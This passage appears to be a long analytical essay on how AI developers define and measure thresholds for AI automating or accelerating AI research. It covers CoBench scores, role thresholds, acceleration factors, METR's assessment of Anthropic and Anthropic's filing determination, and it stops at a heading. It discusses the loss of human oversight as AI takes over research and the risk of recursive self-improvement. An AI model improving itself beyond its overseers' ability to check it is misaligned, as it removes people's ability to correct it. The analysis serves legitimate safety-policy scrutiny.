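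One missing answer doesn't change much. The five initial answers are more interesting because they came from people who work alongside entry-level researchers, and some of them had a different threshold in mind from the one their employer meant. If insiders need a follow-up conversation to agree on what replacing a junior colleague involves, an outside auditor will find it even harder to determine.

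Outside auditors have had limited access. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI used external evaluators for every category tracked in its GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document published with that model, except self-improvement.

### The August 2026 scores

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes big progress on "the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers", based on new figures in Anthropic's August report. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores measure something narrower than the share of a researcher's job that each model can do.

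Anthropic's CoBench benchmark measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic encountered in its own work and has since solved. The benchmark excludes problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Model 2 found the cause of about five in eight of the remaining problems.

The score depends heavily on which problems Anthropic left out. Suppose it had started with 200 problems and removed 100 because Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose them. If Model 2 could diagnose those as well, the same ability would earn it 81% on the full set and 63% on the remainder. Removing problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose should have put it at a disadvantage, yet it still scored higher than Mythos 5, a later model. A gap of four or five points on this test may not mean much.

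According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% on CoBench could fully substitute for its research staff. This makes CoBench one of the few attempts to attach a number to a role threshold. The interpretation is generous, because CoBench tests diagnosis. Finding out why a training run failed is a large part of research engineering, but a researcher also has to choose which run to start and when to give up on an idea. A model could reach 85% without being able to do either. Individual researchers might not reach 85%, since no single Anthropic employee had to diagnose all the problems the company solved.

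Anthropic still bases its conclusions on more than this score. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, and "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The answer might be less clear for the junior role that Anthropic dropped. By August, according to thezvi, a substantial number of engineers said that Anthropic might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months. Nobody had ended up giving that answer in February's survey.

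### Replacing a weapons specialist

Role thresholds have also spread beyond AI research. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote it to cover models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

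Anthropic defines this threshold more precisely than its research threshold. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The specialist is one of a small number of world-leading experts, perhaps hundreds. The model must enable the team to complete the whole process from designing an agent to dispersing it, which the team could not otherwise do without recruiting such a specialist. The comparison is with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, a fixed baseline that prevents risk creep. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

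A direct test would need three teams working on a harmless project that demands the same skills: one alone, one with a specialist and one with the model. If experts scored the results at 20, 80 and 50 out of 100, the specialist would have added 60 points and the model 30. The model would have given significant uplift, but only half as much as the specialist, so it would not be a substitute and would not meet the new threshold.

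Trials of this sort would be hard to run because there are few specialists and a team of this quality is expensive. Uplift alone is much easier to measure. In a trial of planning for known biological weapons, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a detailed marking scheme, and people with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. For the specialist threshold, the company has to estimate what a specialist would have contributed if one had taken part, and whether the model could supply that.

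The new wording also changes which dangers count. thezvi considers a model that stands in for scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A state programme that already employs the experts doesn't need a substitute for them. A model that let those experts work three times as fast would have fitted the 2025 wording better than the current wording. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. By August, The Next Web reported, the company accepted that its models may give significant uplift, but by then the threshold no longer depended on uplift.

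### Ninety percent of the hours

A job is a bundle of tasks, and replacing a worker means covering all the necessary ones. Suppose Wexcombe adopts a role threshold for its own junior researchers, and finds that one of them spends a 40-hour week like this:

| Part of the job | Hours | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 18 | Yes |
| Running and watching experiments | 9 | Yes |
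| Analysing results | 6 | Yes |
| Reading papers and writing notes | 3 | Yes |
| Choosing the next experiment | 2 | No |
| Noticing that a result can't be right | 1 | No |
| Agreeing priorities with other teams | 1 | No |

Write wᵢ for the share of hours that task i takes, and let aᵢ be 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't. The share of hours that AI covers is

C = Σ wᵢaᵢ = 36/40 = 0.9

Whether AI replaces the worker depends on the product

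R = a₁ × a₂ × … × a₇

which is 1 only if AI can do every task. Here it is 0. The weights don't appear in R at all, so a task that takes one hour a week can block replacement as completely as one that takes eighteen. If nobody notices that a result can't be right, the other 39 hours may go into building on a mistake.

Hours are also hard to observe, and companies tend to publish what they can count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. This figure is a share of only one output of the job, so it can't be read as C and is even less informative about R.

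### Large effects before full replacement

Wexcombe's researcher has not lost the job, but the work has changed enormously. If AI did its 36 hours instantly and needed no checking, a project that used to take 40 hours of the researcher's time would take four, and the researcher could run ten projects a week:

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If checking takes six hours per project in practice, each project needs ten hours of the researcher's time, and the researcher can finish four a week. These figures assume that Wexcombe has enough chips to run the extra experiments. At four projects each, 25 people could do what a hundred did before. Wexcombe could dismiss the other 75 or keep them and do four times as much research, but AI would not have met the role threshold in either case.

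METR made this objection to Anthropic's February report, concluding that ruling out full automation was not enough to rule out the risks that Anthropic fears from it. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. AI progress could then speed up massively and bring the same risks, even though the company still needed its researchers. Those risks could therefore be present even if Anthropic's research staff checked every few months and correctly found that AI had not replaced them.

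The last few hours of human work still matter because a person who chooses the experiments and looks at the results may notice that a model is doing something it shouldn't, and can stop it. When AI takes over the whole job, no such check remains unless the company has built another one. A role threshold marks that change better than any measure of speed. But the check weakens well before then, because a researcher who spends four hours on each of ten projects has much less time to notice anything than one who spends the whole week on a single project.

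## Thresholds set by faster AI research

A company can use AI to do several times as much research as before without meeting a role threshold, as long as people still choose the experiments. Some policies therefore also use the pace of AI progress as a measure, and call for stronger safeguards once AI has sped up that progress by a stated factor.

The pace of AI progress matters because safeguards take time to build. If Wexcombe needs three months to build a new protection and progress becomes twice as fast, models improve during those three months as much as they once did in six. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own threshold, which is that risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to be sufficient. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, is also concerned about races between companies. Developers now have to wait for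 new chips and investment, and each can estimate from a rival's stock of chips how fast that rival could be moving. If better software alone could drive very fast progress, developers would no longer have to wait, and they could no longer estimate a rival's speed this way.

Thresholds based on faster AI research are harder to test than thresholds based on tasks, because the pace of research isn't a property of any one model. Testers can give a model a task and see whether it fails, but to find out whether progress has sped up, they have to watch a company for months and then work out what caused any change.

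### Doubling the rate squares the growth

Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had a threshold called AI R&D-5, for a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling". Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips: if a new algorithm halves the calculation needed to train a given model, effective compute doubles. Meeting the threshold meant that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew in one year, or looked set to grow, by as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average year by multiplying three factors:

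4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Growing 35-fold each year for two years multiplies effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, progress at k times the normal rate multiplies it by g^k in a year. Growth by a factor of 70 in a year would therefore be only about 20% faster than the normal rate of progress, although 70 is double the usual factor of 35.

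By April 2026, Anthropic was using much smaller numbers to explain a doubled rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9 times, and at double the rate it grows 81 times. The threshold was still two years of progress in one, so the smaller numbers don't make it easier to reach. They were only an example, with rounder inputs and no factor for improvements after training. Squaring that missing factor of 3 gives 9, which accounts for most of the gap between 81 and the earlier 1,225. Rounding accounts for the rest.

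Mixing the two baselines would cause errors, though, because 81-fold growth in a year is twice the normal pace if normal growth is 9-fold, but only 24% faster than normal if it is 35-fold. The 2026 policy also applies the doubling to "AI aggregate capabilities" instead of effective compute, and doesn't specify how to add capabilities together.

### The change of July 2026

The April wording compared actual progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest it has observed without such contributions, over at least three model generations. Anthropic also now requires that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to" bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it "could".

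Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year on some index before AI was much help. Then the easy ideas run out, and people would manage only 5 points a year without AI but still manage 10 with it. Under the April wording, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but under the July wording the threshold isn't met because 10 points a year is no faster than before. Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind, reasoning that such a trend might well stay level instead of accelerating.

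That is a fair choice if the worry is that oversight will fall behind, since overseers have as much time as before. But half of the progress in this example comes from AI. If someone found a way around whatever was slowing the people down, the pace could jump to 20, and this threshold would provide little advance notice. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI in a loop, and that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

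Both 2026 wordings cover a doubling that Anthropic has either observed or expects. In November 2026, the company determined, based on expected progress, that it had met the threshold.

### Five times, three times or twice as fast

OpenAI's Critical level has two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, which is enough on its own, is a generational improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. If "several months" means sixteen weeks, the company would have gone through four generations, or 80 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before the lagging indicator triggered a halt in development.

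*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that both indicators come too late, and that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to compare one release with another. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body do the evaluation. Two months is about 330 working hours. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, so models would take roughly 13 months from then to reach the limit if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The proposal would replace an acceleration threshold with a task threshold, and METR already has trouble measuring much shorter tasks.

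The leading indicator ought to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI is trying to build something close to what it describes. Fortune (2026) reports that the company aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions. Such a system needn't be superhuman, so OpenAI could reach its goal and still argue that the system was below the Critical level.

OpenAI may not keep these definitions. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was on the way. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, the lower of the two, making Astra the first model it had released externally to do so.

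Google DeepMind has an acceleration level as well as an automation level. Under the company's September 2025 wording, AI reaches the acceleration level by helping to speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates. This leaves more to judgement than a threshold of a twofold or fivefold speedup.

Davidson would set the threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress excludes gains from using more chips. If better algorithms used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every twelve months, they would then do so every four. Davidson thinks this would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. Three halvings in a year amount to an eightfold gain in effective compute from training algorithms alone, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without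 using more compute. The gain would start from models that were already close to dangerous, and progress might soon be faster still.

Because of that last risk, Davidson wants companies to act before they reach three. Unless strong protections are in place, Davidson says they should pause once they have made three years' worth of software progress in eighteen months and AI is plausibly the reason. Progress could jump too suddenly for this warning to come in time, so companies should also pause if AI can do many research tasks on its own. For example, a company might test a model on ten such tasks and argue that if the model can't do five of them, it won't speed up progress much. Davidson presents these proposals as a rough research note.

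| Threshold | What has to speed up | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | 2 | The average for 2018–24 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2 | The expected rate without AI, and the fastest past rate without it |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Time to produce a model generation | 5 | 2024 |
| Davidson | One company's software progress | 3, with a warning at 2 | 2020–23 |

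Anthropic's factor of two and Davidson's factor of three can be equivalent thresholds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold growth, and doubling the rate makes that 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Davidson's warning comes well before either threshold.

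### Code, productivity and progress

Most figures that companies publish about acceleration don't measure the rate of progress, which is how fast the models improve. Code output is how much code the staff produce, and researcher productivity is how much useful research each person gets done. Code output can rise greatly while models improve only a little faster.

Some figures measure faster research even less directly. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune. This measures how much AI the company uses, and agents could spend those days on work that nobody needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers lines of code, research experiments and an index of model capabilities in its section on outputs. For an acceleration threshold, only the index is an output, because code and experiments are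 things a company uses to improve its models.

Anthropic's best-known figure, the eightfold rise in code per engineer, measures code output. Suppose a research project used to take 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as reading and choosing experiments, and AI can help only with the coding. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes 22.5 hours, and a researcher finishes about 1.8 projects in the time one used to take. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so research output could at most double.

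But if every project needs a fixed amount of code, doubling the number of projects would only double the code, and Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. One explanation is that writing code has replaced some of the other work. A researcher might write a quick program to test an idea instead of spending a day thinking about whether it would work. The other explanation is that much of the extra code adds little to research.

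### Kwa's estimate from the code figures

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, mostly accepts the first explanation and estimates how much more research the extra code implies. The simplest version of the model uses a standard formula from economics:

research = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes it is one half. If other work doesn't change, each doubling of the amount of code raises research by 41%, and an eightfold rise multiplies research by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is more than the limit of two because, under this formula, extra code can replace some of the other work.

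How easily code can replace other work is hard to observe, so Kwa tried a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, a number that is higher when the replacement is easier:

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

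The estimate barely changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers move their time to other work, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. That speed frees many hours for the rest of the job. If code substitutes well, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The estimate is stable partly by luck, because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4). A threefold or fiftyfold rise in code would leave much more uncertainty.

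Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI and that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. Both assumptions are doubtful. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code is also wordier. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and adjusting by a middle figure of 1.83 lowers the estimate to about two. People also write things just because it has become easy, such as a web page for monitoring an experiment that they would once have checked by hand. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a survey by asking separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team, since building that web page twenty times faster might add no value.

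Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Small changes in the assumptions can change the result. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives a productivity gain of only 1.6. Counting lines doesn't show how much of the code is unnecessary or nearly worthless. Kwa makes a stronger case for asking companies to measure the quality of their code, and how it relates to research, before they rely on such figures.

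Even a reliable figure for productivity would not give the rate of progress, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in research progress = productivity^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, making staff 2.83 times as productive makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 3.5 times. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives a slightly more pessimistic guess, that making staff three times as fast would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, or between 1.4 and 1.8 times depending on how much a shortage of chips limits research. A company could therefore correctly report eight times as much code, nearly three times as much research per person and progress 1.8 times as fast, and still fall short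 of a threshold set at double the rate of progress.

### Finding a baseline without AI

A claim that the rate of progress has doubled needs a normal rate for comparison. If that rate comes from a past period, a company can't change the period later. But Anthropic's estimate for 2018–24 was rough, and the company called its factor of 3 for improvements after training an "informal estimate". If the true factor was 2, normal growth was about 24 times a year and a doubled rate meant about 550 times, while a factor of 4 would make those figures 47 and 2,200.

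The July 2026 wording uses the fastest past rate instead of the average, so one unusually fast period can permanently raise the threshold. If the fastest three generations came at 1.5 times the average pace, progress now has to reach twice that, or three times the average. Requiring at least three generations prevents a single unusually strong model from setting the threshold.

The other baseline in Anthropic's policy, the rate of progress to expect without AI, fits the concern better, but nobody can observe it. The obvious way to estimate it is to have some researchers work without AI. METR (2026) tried this with open-source developers and found that more of them were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore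 missed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, and likely underestimated the effect. Even a perfect trial would measure how fast individuals finish their tasks, which is closer to measuring productivity than the rate of research progress.

For some methods, the pace of research without AI may not be a meaningful baseline. A reader of *A breakdown of AI capability levels* pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly on material that earlier models produced or graded. The method might not work without those earlier models, so even a fairly old model could count as having more than doubled the pace. The post's author replied that the comparison should cover only work that employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise.

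### Attributing the speed-up to AI

Suppose Wexcombe's progress has sped up. Over the same period it hired 50% more researchers and doubled its computing power, and AI doubled what each researcher gets done. By Greenblatt's formula, progress is now

(1.5 × 2)^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 2.5

times as fast. Without AI, the extra staff and chips would have made it 1.7 times as fast, so AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The detailed test in Anthropic's 2025 policy asked only whether growth had doubled, so a speed-up of 2.5 would have been enough whatever the cause. The 2026 wordings would not count it, because progress is less than twice what Wexcombe could expect without AI. Kwa describes a more extreme case, in which computing power grows eightfold and progress is already five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reaches a factor of two.

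Wexcombe's safety team has equally little time whether AI or extra staff sped up the research. Davidson accepts this, and thinks a company that makes three years of progress in eighteen months should pause at least briefly while it investigates, since many of the protections may be necessary either way. The cause matters more for what happens next, because faster progress produces better AI, which can speed up progress again, whereas adding more staff requires further hiring. Researchers don't yet know whether that loop is strong enough to sustain itself. METR published a note in July 2026 on a paper that models it.

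The split is also less clear in practice than in the formula. If Wexcombe bought the chips because its AI agents had proposed more experiments than it could run, part of the chips' effect is arguably due to AI too.

Both Anthropic and Davidson respond to this uncertainty by requiring only that AI is plausibly responsible. Davidson expects the answer to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab", with trials and staff surveys to settle any doubt. METR's 2025 trial gives some reason to question that. Developers in the trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, but they were judging only their own work on single tasks, which is much easier than judging why a whole company has sped up. If a company is highly confident that AI is the cause, Davidson would accept one year of progress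 in six months as enough for the warning, which would then come a year sooner.

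## How Anthropic judged its research threshold in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress, so it had not met its acceleration threshold. On November 10, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Between those dates, METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic gave different grounds for its decision, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

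### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on July 15. In the public version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, Anthropic also showed that its models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly. The two findings are consistent, because growth can accelerate for a long time before its rate doubles.

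Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report that it gave METR. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In May, METR had urged Anthropic to report more leading indicators. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one such indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

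METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed". These views are compatible, because something with a 40% chance of being true is plausible but probably false. Under the stricter burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy, a plausible crossing would probably have been enough.

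### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its main findings on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try those models itself.

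Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also cautioned that the faster improvement may not carry over to more open-ended work.

METR depends on AI companies for access, which gives it some reason to be lenient with them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. Anthropic did, however, give it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR criticised Anthropic's redactions, though it acknowledged that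 such criticism could affect its future access.

METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore don't know whether safety research kept its share of computing power as progress sped up.

### The capability index

METR's main public evidence is a capability index. No single benchmark can show whether progress has sped up over two or three years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy one. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

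| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

A LessWrong comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained in one year what would have taken nearly two at the earlier rate.

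The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. As with time horizons, the size of a model's gain depends on how much harder the newest tasks are than the earlier ones. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Every estimate in the table is above one, which is decent evidence that progress on benchmarks has sped up. The index can't show whether the factor is above two, and later estimates will be harder because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

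METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate how much its models' progress has sped up since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the others' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. In the first case the true figure is probably below 1.9, while in the second there is less reason to lower it.

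Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise improved at the usual pace, though one could argue this from the public models alone. He adds that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9. Six weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic's published estimate had been "at least" 1.5.

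A jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay replotted METR's points and found that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. A year at the new slope would add about 24 points, and a jump of five or six would bring the total to about 30, double the old pace. The next year, without another jump, would add only 24, so a company would find that progress had doubled if it looked back at the first year, but not if it forecast the second.

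### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but described this figure as substantially uncertain.

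The interviews that METR could describe support both sides. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

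In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer proposed a different cause. On the public index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's trend changed by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain from large-scale training in reasoning, a year later. Nobody had credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. A delayed gain at Anthropic would also help explain the figure of 1.4, because METR's earlier period already includes most of the time after OpenAI sped up, so the industry as a whole accelerated less after that period.

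METR's account of late 2025 is compatible with this. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high since. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own speed-up, so a new training method may sustain a faster pace for some time. METR thinks AI is now the main cause of Anthropic's fast pace, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence outsiders would need to compare the explanations. If the pace keeps rising well beyond double, a one-off gain will become a less plausible explanation.

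The 80% figure also matters for the arithmetic of the threshold, because Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without AI as well as with past rates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times the old one. Actual progress is then only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 / 1.18). At a constant 80% share, the overall rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. On the other hand, people working without AI might no longer manage even the old pace, because they have already found the easier improvements. If they could manage only 0.95 times the old rate, AI would have doubled it already. METR's public figures can't decide between these cases.

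### Cotra's case that Anthropic had already crossed

The day after METR published its assessment, METR employee Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Cotra reasoned that METR had found progress about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration that remained, and that this matched Anthropic's wording of the threshold.

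Cotra then worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if this is true. Effective compute depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power doesn't change, the speed-up is the square root of the gain in labour:

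speed-up in algorithms = √(gain in labour)

An improvement of 2 to 3 times therefore needs a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it must now be about 10 times, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. Greenblatt's formula gives a much smaller productivity gain, 3.5 times, for doubling the pace of research. Cotra's figure is higher because doubling overall capabilities requires more than doubling the pace of research when compute grows no faster than usual.

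In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible given how badly developers in its 2025 trial judged their own speed.

Cotra's calculation can also be used to argue against the conclusion. Kwa used Anthropic's code output to estimate a productivity gain of only about 2.5 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and compute normally contribute equally, overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and something other than AI must explain the rest of the doubling. Newer internal models may help more than the ones behind Kwa's estimate. Whether AI has doubled progress depends heavily on whether researchers are ten times as productive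 or closer to three times, and nobody has measured this well.

### Three versions of the filing

Anthropic announced its own answer in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement that describes the risks to its business, and investors can sue if the statement is misleading. Zinner compared the wording of Anthropic's statement with that of two later amendments.

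In the October version of its filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. In the amended version of November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's reports came out three days later. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had determined that the threshold had been met, and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

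The system card and the filing address different questions, although they appear to contradict each other. Mythos 5.2 could have met the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, but Anthropic didn't think it was close to that. The determination in the filing concerned the pace of improvement across models, including future ones. A company could double that pace with a series of models even if none of them could replace its staff.

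For the same reason, evaluators could assess each new model carefully and still miss the acceleration. If each release is only slightly better than the last but releases come twice as often, no single system card will contain anything alarming.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects the doubling. In the filing, Anthropic said that much of its evidence on acceleration came from lagging indicators. Researchers can measure a model's benchmark scores only after they have built it, and they need scores from several models to establish a trend.

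Suppose Wexcombe's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and the company measures progress over the previous twelve months. On January 1 the pace doubles to 30. By July 1, the previous twelve months contain six slow months and six fast ones:

7.5 + 15 = 22.5 points

This is only 1.5 times the normal rate. Wexcombe won't measure a full doubling until the end of December, a year after the faster pace began. If the policy counted only observed progress, the company would by then have made two years' worth of progress in one year without the safeguards. Because the policy includes "or expect", the company can act in July if it has good reason to think the pace will last.

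If Anthropic's forecast had been wrong and its acceleration had levelled off at 1.7, the company would have begun building safeguards before it needed them, which is usually a less serious mistake than starting a year late. A greater problem is that a forecast leaves much to the company's judgement. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Two companies with the same data could reach opposite determinations, and it would take years to find out which had forecast better.

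Anthropic used this latitude to declare the threshold met sooner than its observations required. It was about to sell shares, so it had some commercial reason to wait, but it also had a legal reason not to leave investors with an outdated statement. Even so, it said it was still assessing the data.

### What outsiders could check

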